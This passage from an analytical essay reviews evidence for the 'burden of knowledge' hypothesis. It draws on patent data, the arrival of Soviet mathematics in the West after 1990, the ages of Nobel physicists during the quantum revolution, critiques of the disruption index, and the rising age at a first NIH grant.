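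In Jones's model, the narrowing of expertise is the more important finding. Jones measured it by how often an inventor's next patent was in a different technology class, out of 414 classes. This happened 53.5 percent of the time on average, and the figure fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The decline appeared in 34 of 36 types of technology and was statistically significant in 20. Jones included only pairs of patents applied for within three years of each other. Inventors who wait longer between patents are more likely to change field, and fewer long waits can be observed near the end of the records, so including all pairs could have created a false decline.

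The measure covers only patents with a single inventor, because a narrow specialist can contribute to patents in many fields by joining different teams. Jones found that inventors in teams changed field as often as before, and suggested that teamwork made up for individuals' narrower expertise. Alternatively, as teams became more common, inventors with broad projects may have been the most likely to join one, leaving people with narrower projects to work alone. Solo inventors would then change field less often even if no individual had become more specialized.

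Team size is easier to measure but has more possible causes, such as cheaper communication or more generous rules for naming inventors. The opening of Soviet mathematics to the West is a more direct test, because it suddenly gave some fields more new knowledge than others. In the patent data, Jones links larger teams to a decline of about 50 percent in patents per US research worker since 1975. Inventors shared each patent with more people, but they did not become consistently slower to produce the next one. Larger teams can explain only part of the decline, because the trend for US inventors implies that their teams grew by about half over the period, which would reduce patents per person by a third.

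### Comparing deep and shallow technologies

To compare the depth of knowledge across fields, Jones measured the size of the citation tree behind each patent, which includes the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with larger trees had larger teams, as the model predicts. In the simplest estimate, a patent with a tree one standard deviation above the average had about 0.15 more inventors than a patent with an average tree, and at two standard deviations the difference was about 0.4. Below the average, tree size made almost no difference to team size. The relationship remained when Jones adjusted for the number of patents cited directly, so it was not simply the result of larger teams adding more citations.

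Solo inventors were also less likely to change field when their first patent had a larger tree, but the difference was less than 1 percentage point per standard deviation in most estimates. Jones gives this result less weight because the trees contain mainly recent patents. A large tree may therefore indicate a field where inventing has recently been easy, which inventors have little reason to leave.

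The data fit the prediction of equal training across technologies surprisingly well. Among people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33, the average age at first patent was between 29 and 30 in 30 of 36 types of technology. It was 29.9 for drugs and 29.1 for furniture and house fixtures, although drug patents had twice as many inventors on average. A citation tree one standard deviation larger was associated with a first patent at most about 0.1 years later.

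However, the age limits also shrink differences between fields, and some still remain. The average age was 29.8 in drugs and medicine as a whole and 29.1 in mechanical technologies. With 456 and 1,190 people in these groups, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is in the direction we would expect if deeper fields took longer to learn. The working paper reports no variation in age across fields, while Jones's 2009 abstract reports "little variation," which fits the data better. Ages could also be similar because universities run their degrees on similar timetables in every subject, so that graduates start work at similar ages whatever they studied and however much they could earn elsewhere.

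The patents therefore provide some support for all six predictions, though more for some than for others. The growth of teams is the best documented. The evidence for a later start and narrower expertise comes from smaller and more selective samples. The prediction that training is equally long across fields has the weakest support, because the data would look much the same if fields differed moderately. It would be risky to conclude from these results that a shallow field outside commercial technology must train people for as long as a deep one.

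### Teams and breadth in the rest of science

Teams have grown in academic publishing as well as in patenting. Jones and two colleagues analyzed about 20 million journal articles published since 1955. Average team size grew by 15 to 20 percent per decade, with increases in 170 of 171 subfields of science and engineering and in all 54 subfields of social science. By 2005, more than 80 percent of papers in science and engineering and more than half of those in social science had several authors. The cost of laboratory equipment cannot explain all of this growth, since most social scientists do not need any. But cheaper travel and communication would also have affected almost every field, so the breadth of the trend does not show that the burden of knowledge caused it.

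Work by teams is also cited more often. Science and engineering papers published between 1995 and 2005 averaged 12 citations if written by teams and 4.6 if written by one author, and the team papers were more than four times as likely to receive over 100. Team patents averaged only 18 percent more citations than solo patents. These differences suggest why researchers might choose to collaborate, but they do not show that collaboration improves the same piece of research. Teams may take on larger projects, and several authors have more colleagues who might cite them.

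The growth of the literature is a poor guide to how quickly researchers must specialize. Jones calculates that the number of articles published each year grew by 5.5 percent annually, so someone who reads a fixed number would cover a share that shrinks at the same rate. The chance that a solo inventor changed field fell by only about 6 percent in a decade. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that researchers can safely ignore most new articles. Training lengthens as foundational knowledge grows, because researchers must master more earlier results and methods to reach the frontier. Counting publications can't measure that growth.

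More direct evidence of narrowing comes from the publication records of 2.3 million scientists. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues divided science into 292 fields and counted scientists as specialists if at least half of their first-author papers were in one field, and as generalists otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 55 percent in the 1960s to 40 percent in the 2010s. In another version of the paper, with a sample of 2.8 million, the share fell from 49 to 36 percent. The level evidently depends on the sample, but the decline is roughly the same size in both versions.

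Among scientists with at least ten papers, 82 percent stayed on the same side of the dividing line throughout their careers. This suggests that science became more specialized mainly because newer scientists were more specialized from the start, as one would expect if people choose how narrowly to specialize during training. It could also mean that universities and employers increasingly selected people who already preferred to specialize.

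The classification is unreliable for people with few papers, and Risha and colleagues included people with as few as three. A scientist whose work is spread over three fields in proportions of 40, 30 and 30 percent is a generalist by their definition. But if that scientist has only three papers, there is a 78 percent chance that at least two are in the same field, which would make the scientist a specialist. Scientists who started recently have had less time to publish, so the data may exaggerate the decline in generalists. They required at least five years of publishing history, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

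Their results also cast doubt on how well a team of specialists can replace a broad individual. Among teams that covered several fields, teams of generalists were about 31 percent more likely than teams of specialists to write a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors cite without citing the work it built on. This comparison adjusts for team size, year and career age, but not for ability or choice of problem. If even part of the difference is real, narrow expertise is a greater disadvantage than in the basic version of Jones's model, where people assemble a team instantly and effortlessly.

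The September 2026 study by Nee and colleagues supports only part of this account. Teams grew even faster than in the earlier data and papers became narrower, but the breadth of established authors hardly changed. Papers cited a stable or slightly wider range of work, so researchers were still using ideas from outside their specialties. Each standard deviation of experience in a paper's subfield was associated with about 8 percent more citations, while the estimate for breadth was smaller and compatible with no effect.

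The studies may disagree about individuals partly because they cover different periods. Specialization could have increased for decades and then leveled off, and Nee and colleagues examine only the most recent years. The studies also differ in whose knowledge they measure. In their main measure, Nee and colleagues count all of an author's publications from the previous five years, including those where coauthors supplied much of the expertise. A statistician who works with a cardiologist one year and an ecologist the next will appear broad without having learned much cardiology or ecology. Risha and colleagues count only first-authored papers, which are probably a better guide to what a person knows.

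The same pattern appears in the patents, where inventors working alone changed field less often over time but those in teams did not. Individual researchers may therefore have become narrower even if the range of their work, including work done in teams, has stayed the same, though that stability does not show that they have. Testing this would require evidence of what researchers can do without their colleagues, such as solo papers and patents, which are becoming rarer as teams do more of the work in science.

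## Western mathematics after the Soviet collapse

Teams could also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, so a better test of the burden of knowledge would be a sudden arrival of knowledge that affected some fields much more than others. Something close to this happened in mathematics around 1990, when the collapse of the Soviet Union gave Western mathematicians access to decades of results that few of them knew.

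### Why Soviet results were new to the West

The Soviet state controlled where its mathematicians traveled, what they published and whom they wrote to. According to the economists Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, a 1936 political campaign against the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin cemented their isolation. Luzin was accused of, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost exclusively in Russian and in Soviet journals.

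Some of this work did reach the West. American scientific societies and businesses began translating Soviet journals as early as 1949, but Western scientists often overlooked the translations. In 1962, NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959 and translated journals had already described. Soviet authors also kept some of their best work for books, which rarely appeared in English.

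Around 1990 the restrictions ended, and Soviet mathematicians began to visit and emigrate. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 was about 40 percent above the earlier trend, so Americans were evidently catching up on work they had missed.

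How much Soviet work Western mathematicians had missed varied by subfield, largely because of where a few exceptional people had happened to work. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow that attracted brilliant students for decades, while John Milnor and Raoul Bott did something similar for the topology of manifolds in the United States. Politics also mattered, since statistics was a risky specialty in the Soviet Union, where so much data was sensitive. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics.

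These differences make the collapse a useful natural experiment. In Jones's terms, the distance to the frontier, D, increased more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong. Experts in both countries had expected the Soviet system to last, so mathematicians had not chosen their specialties with its end in mind.

### Team size before and after 1990

In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used this experiment to test whether a larger body of knowledge leads to larger teams. They collected papers in 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010. They excluded those with a Soviet author, because the new freedom to write papers with Soviet colleagues could have enlarged teams by itself. This left 563,462 papers.

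They ranked the subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers between 1984 and 1989. They mainly compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras).

| Subfields | Authors per paper, 20 years before | Authors per paper, 20 years after | Increase | Percentage increase |
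|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 33 |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 0.29 | 23 |

The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups. It uses the increase in the Soviet-poor subfields to estimate the effect of everything that affected mathematics in general, such as email and cheaper flights. If teams in the Soviet-rich subfields had also grown by 23 percent, they would have averaged about 1.65 authors after 1990. They averaged 1.78, which is 8 percent more, or roughly one additional author for every eight papers.

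Agrawal and colleagues obtain the same figure from a regression:

$$\ln(\text{authors}_{it})=\beta\,(\text{SovietRich}_i\times\text{After}_t)+\text{subfield}_i+\text{year}_t+e_{it}$$

The subscript i is a paper and t is its year of publication. The subfield term accounts for lasting differences between subfields, the year term accounts for changes common to all of them, and e is the unexplained remainder. SovietRich × After equals 1 for papers in Soviet-rich subfields after 1990 and 0 for all others, so β measures the extra growth in Soviet-rich subfields after 1990. The estimate of β is 0.078, with a standard error of 0.012.

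The comparison assumes that teams in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the collapse. This is plausible because the gap between the groups was stable from 1971 to 1990. The gap then widened gradually until 2010, becoming statistically significant after about eight years. A slow response would make sense if it depended on new mathematicians entering the field, but something else could also have affected the Soviet-rich subfields during those two decades.

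The main comparison has only six subfields, so an unrelated change in one of them could greatly affect the result, and the standard error is probably too small. Agrawal and colleagues found extra growth of 5 percent when they compared the top three subfields with all 30 others, and 4 percent when they counted the top five or the top ten as Soviet-rich. A smaller effect is expected when the two groups differ less. However, the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used each subfield's exact rank instead of two groups. There is therefore good evidence that teams grew faster in the most Soviet subfields, but weaker evidence that each increase in Soviet knowledge made teams larger.

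Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the expansion of knowledge explains about 24 percent of team growth in the Soviet-rich subfields, which is the extra 8 percent divided by the total growth of 33 percent. The true share could be larger, because the calculation ignores knowledge that accumulated equally in both groups. It could also be smaller, because results may be harder to absorb when they arrive suddenly than when they arrive gradually. The figure also does not carry over easily to other sciences. Mathematicians work in unusually small teams, whereas expensive equipment probably explains much of the team growth in fields like particle physics.

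### Citations and specialization

If Soviet knowledge was the reason for the larger teams, the mathematicians in them should have been using it. Agrawal and colleagues checked the reference lists of 1,012 papers published in leading journals in the years around the collapse. Papers in Soviet-rich subfields gained about 0.4 more references each to articles in Soviet journals than papers in Soviet-poor subfields did, a substantial change given that the average paper in the sample had only 0.3 such references. The gain was largest among papers with more authors, as expected if people formed teams to cope with the new material, although larger teams may also know more of the literature.

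The burden of knowledge should also make individual researchers specialize more narrowly. Agrawal and colleagues counted the detailed subject categories in which each person had published over the previous five years. After 1990, the number fell by 7 percent in Soviet-rich subfields relative to Soviet-poor ones. Among people five years into their publishing careers, it fell by 6 percent. But for the same individuals followed over time, it fell by only about 1 percent, so most of the change came from differences between earlier and later mathematicians rather than from people narrowing in mid-career. This fits the idea that researchers settle on their breadth of expertise during training.

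At least part of the decline has a simpler explanation. Someone who publishes fewer papers will usually appear in fewer categories, even if they know just as much. These estimates do not adjust for the number of papers, and doing so could change them a lot, because Americans in the most Soviet fields did start publishing less.

### Competition from émigrés

Soviet mathematicians brought their results to the West and also applied for jobs there. Borjas and Doran identified 1,051 who emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 were few compared with the 29,392 American mathematicians in the data, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, while the Americans averaged 7. In 1991, unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached an unprecedented 12 percent, and the American Mathematical Society named the growing number of highly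 qualified recent immigrants seeking academic jobs as a leading cause.

Borjas and Doran estimated the effect on American mathematicians by measuring how closely each one's earlier publications matched the Soviet distribution of fields. They found that after 1992 an American whose work matched it perfectly would publish 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. The typical loss was smaller, since this estimate compares two extremes. Mathematicians in their first ten years of publishing were especially likely to stop altogether.

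Competition of this kind could enlarge teams even if nobody had more to learn. People who need more publications to keep their jobs can share the work with coauthors and spread their risk over several projects. The loss of output also fits the burden of knowledge, since mathematicians who are studying many new results will publish less for a while. But on most of Borjas and Doran's measures, the losses were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s, which is hard to explain by a temporary period of study.

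Agrawal and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at Japan, which had access to the Soviet results but no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams in Soviet-rich subfields grew by an extra 7 percent, almost as much as in the full sample. The estimate was about 10 percent in the less prominent journals, which presumably attract fewer foreign authors. Team growth in these data was also related to each subfield's exact rank, and the relationship was statistically significant.

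This is good evidence that competition for local jobs did not produce the whole effect. It is weaker evidence against competition for journal space, which is international, and it covers papers in Japanese journals rather than people living in Japan. Borjas and Doran found that the effect on mathematicians' productivity varied by country with the number of émigrés who arrived and the country's connection to the global market for publications. Agrawal and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a role for competition. In the journal version of their study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), they describe the growth of teams as consistent with the burden of knowledge. That wording seems right, since some of the 8 percent may well have come from the job market.

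### Training time and breadth over the longer run

Agrawal and colleagues used the experiment to identify an effect on teamwork and specialization, but they did not measure how long mathematicians studied or how old they were when they started to publish.

Training did not necessarily lengthen as well. Agrawal and colleagues found larger teams and narrower expertise. Both findings fit Jones's model of inventors, in which deeper fields do not require longer training. If newcomers had to learn a fixed set of skills, training would lengthen in any subfield where Soviet results became essential. One could test which account fits better by comparing the ages of new mathematicians in Soviet-rich and Soviet-poor subfields before and after 1990.

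In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) examined mathematics as a whole, studying 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. They found birth years for some of these researchers in public sources. The average age at first publication in one of the journals increased significantly, as did the number of coauthors and the number of references in single-author papers.

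Brendel's doctoral dissertation on the same subject, *Die Last des Wissens* (2018), covers 840 mathematicians whose first article in the data appeared when they were between 25 and 45. Their average age at that first article was 28.3 in 1950 and in the low thirties during the 1960s. It was 35.4 in 2012 but 33.4 a year later, so single-year figures are noisy. Over the whole period, the average rose by about one year per decade, or by 0.8 years when Brendel starts the data in 1960 and adjusts for team size and journal.

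The rise slowed in later years, with no obvious acceleration after the Soviet results arrived. This is weak evidence against an effect on training, because the data combine subfields that gained much knowledge with others that gained little. The 840 people are also a selective sample. They are about 3 percent of the mathematicians whose first articles Brendel analyzed for other purposes, and those with public birth dates are probably more prominent than most.

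Researchers can also be older when they first publish in a good journal because the journal has become harder to get into. Brendel's results for economists suggest that this matters. After adjustments for field, journal and other characteristics, economists' age at first publication rose by 1.0 year per decade for nine top journals, but by only 0.55 years for any journal. Brendel attributes the difference to stronger competition for space in the top journals. Before the adjustments, the two increases were much closer (0.98 and 0.84 years per decade). Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, also report that economists have become older at first publication. Some of the rise among mathematicians probably reflects longer training, but these data can't show how much.

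Later generations of mathematicians also took longer to move into additional fields. In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran divided mathematics and the theoretical sciences into 63 fields and followed people from their first publication. The average person who started between 1945 and 1956 reached a third field after 18 years, compared with about 30 years for those who started between 1969 and 1980. Over three decades, people who started in the late 1940s published in an average of 3.8 fields, while those who started in the late 1970s published in 2.9.

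One reason could be that a larger community supports narrower specialists. Borjas and Doran estimate from differences between 44 countries that a fivefold increase in the number of mathematicians would reduce the average number of fields by 0.14. The number of people publishing grew more than sevenfold between the 1950s and the 1990s, which on the same estimate would explain less than 0.2 fields of the 0.9-field decline. The burden of knowledge is a plausible cause of much of the rest, though Borjas and Doran did not measure it directly.

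The narrowing stopped among mathematicians who entered the profession around 1990, and may have reversed slightly. Borjas and Doran suggest that teamwork was the reason, because mathematicians are more likely to enter a new field when a paper has more authors. Coauthored papers can make people look broader than they are. But those who entered a new field with coauthors were slightly more likely to return to it later in papers of their own, so some probably did learn from their collaborators.

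Agrawal and colleagues measured the 7 percent decline in breadth in the Soviet-rich subfields relative to the Soviet-poor subfields, at a time when newcomers to mathematics in general had stopped becoming narrower. The decline may therefore mean that mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields narrowed, or only that they broadened less than their colleagues elsewhere.

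## Young physicists in the quantum revolution

When Soviet results reached the West, mathematicians had more to learn. Quantum mechanics may have left physicists in the early twentieth century with less to learn, because it replaced part of what their teachers knew. If having less to learn lets people start sooner, the age at which physicists made their discoveries should have fallen in that period, without a similar fall in other fields.

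*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) compared fields by dating the prizewinning work of 525 Nobel laureates: 182 in physics, 153 in chemistry and 190 in medicine. Most of these laureates were also in Jones's earlier study, so the general rise in their ages over the century does not independently confirm that study's result. The new information is how ages changed within each field.

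| Field | Average age, work up to 1905 | Average age, work from 1985 | Increase in years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 | 3.3 |

Physicists did their prizewinning work at an average age of 37.2. They were the youngest of the three groups over the whole period, but the oldest after 1985. Their reputation for early brilliance comes from a few decades. The share of prizewinning physics done by age 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923. The share done by age 40 rose from 60 percent before 1905 to a peak of 78 percent in 1934, then fell to 19 percent by 2000. In chemistry, the share done by age 40 fell from 66 percent in 1900 to almost zero a century later, and in medicine it had no substantial trend.

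Jones and Weinberg fitted smooth curves to the data, so the peak years are approximate. The 1923 peak could fall anywhere between 1905 and 1942. But they found similar shifts in physics using sources other than the Nobel Prize, and population aging does not explain the changes.

The figures for recent decades probably exaggerate the later rise. The data end with the prizes of 2008, so work done after 1985 counts only if it won within 23 years. The data therefore miss a physicist who made a discovery in 1990 at age 30 and won in 2020, whereas someone who made a discovery that year at age 60 probably had to win quickly to win at all. This leaves too few young discoverers in the late group compared with earlier groups, whose members had longer to win. Bjørk, who grouped laureates by the year of the prize instead, found an average age of 42 among physicists honored since 1995.

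Changes over time within fields explain 12.3 percent of the variation in laureates' ages at discovery, about five times as much as lasting differences between fields (2.5 percent). The larger figure seems to include the differences between fields, and without them the ratio would be closer to four. In both cases, when a scientist worked predicts their age at discovery better than their field does, though most of the variation is explained by neither.

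### What changed along with physicists' ages

Jones and Weinberg looked for other features of physics that rose and fell at about the same time, and one was the share of theoretical work. They classified each prizewinning achievement by whether it had an important theoretical component. In physics, the share with such a component peaked at 46 percent in 1933.

The age at which laureates received their highest degree also changed. In the early twentieth century, most laureates had this degree by age 25. In physics, the share who did rose further before falling toward zero by the end of the century. This share is estimated to have peaked in 1911, but the margin of error is 25 years on either side, so the estimate can't show whether earlier degrees came before earlier discoveries.

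The third marker is the age of the papers that leading work cites. For each year, Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most-cited papers in each field and calculated the average age of their references. They subtracted the average for the rest of science and engineering to remove changes in citation habits that affected all fields. Physicists' reliance on recent papers, relative to other fields, peaked in 1935. As Weinberg explained to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), if physicists could do important work while citing mostly recent papers, their older colleagues gained little from knowing the older ones better.

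The first two markers also predict the ages of individual laureates:

$$\text{age at achievement}=31.9+0.304\times\text{age at doctorate}-4.43\times\text{theory}$$

In the equation, Theory equals 1 for theoretical work and 0 for empirical work. On average, theorists made their great achievements 4.4 years earlier than empirical researchers, and finishing the doctorate a year later was associated with making the achievement 0.3 years later. The equation predicts an age of about 35 for a theorist who finished the doctorate at 25, 39.5 for an empirical researcher who also finished at 25, and 41 for an empirical researcher who finished at 30.

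These effects are too small to account for most of what happened in physics. Jones found that laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about 4 years per century. At 0.3 years of delay for each of those years, their achievements would come 1.2 years later. If the share of theoretical work had fallen from 46 percent to zero, the average age would have risen by 2 years. Both figures are far below the 13-year rise in the table, even if that rise is somewhat exaggerated. But the date of a degree is a rough measure of how much someone had to learn, and people keep learning after it, so the effect of training may be larger than the equation's estimate.

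### Less to learn, or more theory

The timing points to quantum mechanics, which physicists developed between 1900 and 1927. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) contrasts revolutions like this one with normal science. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which is a theory and worked examples of how to use it, and they work on puzzles that the paradigm should be able to solve. When they fail, they usually blame themselves rather than the theory. For example, Newton's theory seemed for sixty years to predict only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to Earth. Few people took proposals to change the law of gravity seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics.

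A field enters a crisis when enough of its persistent failures matter to enough people. Researchers try out conflicting versions of the theory and no longer agree on what counts as a solution. In the months before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics in 1925, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was so confused he wished he had become a movie comedian. Less than five months later, Heisenberg's work had restored Pauli's hope. A revolution ends the crisis by replacing all or part of the old paradigm with an incompatible one.

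Normal science adds to the foundational knowledge that newcomers must master, while a revolution can make some of it unnecessary. Jones and Weinberg illustrate this with Heisenberg, who nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism. He invented matrix mechanics two years later and formulated the uncertainty principle two years after that.

Heisenberg's doctoral examination complicates the example. As the American Institute of Physics recounts in *The Sad Story of Heisenberg's Doctorate*, the experimental physicist Wilhelm Wien asked him in July 1923 to derive the resolving power of an interferometer, which Heisenberg had used in Wien's laboratory course. Heisenberg could not derive it, or that of a telescope or microscope, and he could not explain how a storage battery works. Wien saw no reason to pass him, but Heisenberg's supervisor, the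 theorist Arnold Sommerfeld, thought he was brilliant. Heisenberg passed with the equivalent of a C.

Heisenberg had studied classical physics, however. His dissertation was a 59-page calculation of when a smoothly flowing liquid becomes turbulent, a problem so hard that Sommerfeld said he would not have given it to any other student. But he knew little experimental physics and never made up for it. In the fall of 1923 his father asked James Franck, a leading experimentalist, to teach his son some, but Franck gave up. Heisenberg's case shows that someone could transform theoretical physics without mastering the experimental side. This may be because old knowledge had lost its value or because theorists had never needed much experimental knowledge.

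The data are ambiguous in the same way. Quantum mechanics may have made part of classical physics less useful, so that newcomers of every kind had less to learn. Or physics may just have become more theoretical for a while, and theorists tend to peak early. The two explanations overlap, since theorists are often thought to peak early because abstract work draws less on accumulated knowledge.

Jones and Weinberg report two results that suggest a shift to theory was not the whole explanation. Theorists and empirical researchers, taken separately, each became younger and then older. Individual physicists followed over time also began citing more recent papers, a tendency that peaked around 1920, so the change in citations did not come only from young physicists replacing old ones.

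A field whose papers cite mostly recent work can still require a lot of learning. Researchers rarely cite what everyone learns from textbooks, and a field that publishes many new papers will cite many of them even if its foundations are as hard to learn as before. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found that computer science papers cite work that is 7.1 years old on average, the lowest of any discipline they studied, compared with 12.7 years in mathematics. Yet computer science doctorates in the United States take about as long as those in science and engineering overall.

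Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified a cause. The ages and the markers moved together, but quantum mechanics was a single episode, and universities, funding and the size of the profession were changing at the same time. The data fit the idea that a revolution can reduce the burden of knowledge better than they fit a fixed link between physics and youth, but other explanations remain possible.

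### Newcomers and the disruption index

Kuhn had a different explanation for the youth of revolutionaries. He thought the inventors of new paradigms were almost always very young or very new to the field, because such people have little commitment to its traditional rules. That would give newcomers an advantage whether or not there was less to learn. Kuhn admitted that the claim was close to a cliché and badly needed systematic study.

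Recent studies of millions of careers test a similar idea. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes an analysis by Cui and colleagues of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As their careers went on, these scientists combined existing ideas in more unusual ways but became less likely to write disruptive papers. In a 2022 version of the study, Cui and colleagues found that the average age of scientists' references rose from about eight to twelve years over a 40-year career. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the paper a scientist cites most over their career typically came out two years before their own first paper.

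Most of this research relies on the disruption index, which scores a paper by how later authors cite it:

$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score is supposed to mean that the paper made earlier work unnecessary.

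Suppose six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If the author had also cited a famous article that 30 unrelated papers cite, the score would drop to 4/40, or 0.1, although the discovery would be the same. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) shows with simulations that longer reference lists lower scores because they are more likely to include a highly cited paper. Missing data can raise scores instead, since a paper whose references are absent from the database gets the maximum score of 1 (*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, 2024).

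Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the disruption index altogether. A paper can score 0.33 with only three later papers in the calculation, which is not evidence of a revolution. When they labeled all the countries in Cui and colleagues' data, Iraq and Nigeria ranked first, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 percent of their papers. China had 26.9 percent, although its scientists were, on average, at almost the same career stage as those in Iraq and Nigeria. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect the citation habits of small or poorly funded research systems.

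This is a strong objection to ranking countries by disruption, but a weaker one to following the same scientists as they age, since most of them do not change countries. Still, citation habits may change with age, and the index can't distinguish that from a decline in originality.

*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined more than 29 million articles and defined beginners as authors with no earlier publications. Teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades. But the overall correlation is only 0.11, so the share of beginners explains about 1 percent of the variation in disruption rankings.

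Kamal and Baten also found that teams with many beginners cite less popular papers, though not more recent ones. This may be a sign of independent thinking, but it could also raise their scores automatically, because few other papers cite obscure references, which keeps N_k small. Teams with many beginners also scored higher on a second measure, based on how unusual a paper's combination of references is, which does not depend on later citations. However, Cui and colleagues found that unusual combinations become more common as scientists age. The two studies measure unusual combinations differently, and one compares teams while the other follows individuals, but even so, their results are hard to reconcile.

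Other research gives Kuhn's view some support without using the index. Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) reports that Mikko Packalen, Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues dated the first appearance of words and phrases in biomedical papers and found that younger authors were more likely to use new ones. Using a new term early is a modest kind of innovation, but it can't be a product of a researcher's citation habits.

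None of these findings shows that beginners need little training, because a fifth-year doctoral student who has not yet published counts as a beginner, and so does a student who carries out a supervisor's idea.

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, separate being new to a field from being new to research. They measured how quickly the number of fields in which a scientist has published, F, grows with the number of papers, N:

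$$F\sim N^{\beta}$$

Herbert Simon worked in economics, psychology and computer science, and each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65 percent (β = 0.72). For a specialist physicist, a doubling added only 17 percent (β = 0.23). Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, disruption declined with age in every group, but those who moved between fields most often were about as disruptive late in their careers as the most specialized were at the start. These frequent movers also published fewer papers a year and have become rarer over time.

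These people were new to the field but had decades of research experience. If their advantage is real, it suggests that a fresh start does not require short training. The advantage may be partly an artifact, because readers in the new field could cite a paper without citing its references from the author's old field, which raises the score. People who manage to change fields repeatedly may also be unusually able, which could explain some of the advantage.

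### What an easily entered field would look like

A new field can still be hard to enter. *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields* (Wray, 2004) found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of the significant discoveries in the first 22 years of bacteriology. Wray argues that researchers first had to work their way into the center of the scientific community to get the resources and contacts that such discoveries required. That would delay researchers even in a field with almost nothing to learn.

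The field of neural networks seems to have been more open to the young when it was new. For *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991), Rappa and Debackere surveyed researchers around the world in 1990. Among academics who had entered the field before it was respectable, nearly 70 percent had been students when they started, compared with about 54 percent of those who came later. The pioneers who started as students were 24 on average when they entered the field. But the survey reached only people who were still active, and early entrants who had begun in middle age were more likely to have retired by then. Most of the students were doctoral students, and the survey did not measure the importance of their contributions.

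A field counts as easy to enter, then, only if people who are young or new to it make up as large a share of its discoverers as of its researchers. A fast-growing field will have many young discoverers because it has many young researchers. The comparison should also be between people doing similar work, because a field with a lot of theory may look easy to enter even if its experiments take years to learn.

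Leading papers would have to rely mostly on recent work, and newcomers would have to be able to manage without the older knowledge behind it, including knowledge from other fields. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), an analysis of 1.5 million preprints in 175 fields, found that small interdisciplinary teams tend to start new fields by combining distant ones. The founders may have little to learn about the new field only because they have already trained in an older one. Recent knowledge can also be hard to get without the right colleagues. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research by the economist Esposito, who found that an inventor's premature death reduced their collaborators' later patenting more in fields where patents cite recent work.

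Early degrees would not be enough evidence on training, because universities can bring them about by changing their rules. People who trained briefly would have to do as well as similar people who trained for longer, and their work would have to remain useful as the field developed. They would also need to have chosen their own questions. Rappa and Debackere note that graduate students are often content to let a supervisor choose the problem, so newcomers could publish many papers in a field while experienced researchers still chose the problems, which is the part of research that takes longest to learn.

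## The rising age at first research grant in US biomedicine

A first R01 grant is the usual sign that a biomedical scientist in the US has begun to choose their own problems. The R01 is the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder in the field, and it typically supports a scientist's own research program for about five years. Scientists now get their first R01 at a much older age than they did a few decades ago. They may need more time to learn, which the burden of knowledge would explain, or they may be ready as early as before but spend longer waiting for a job or for money, which it would not.

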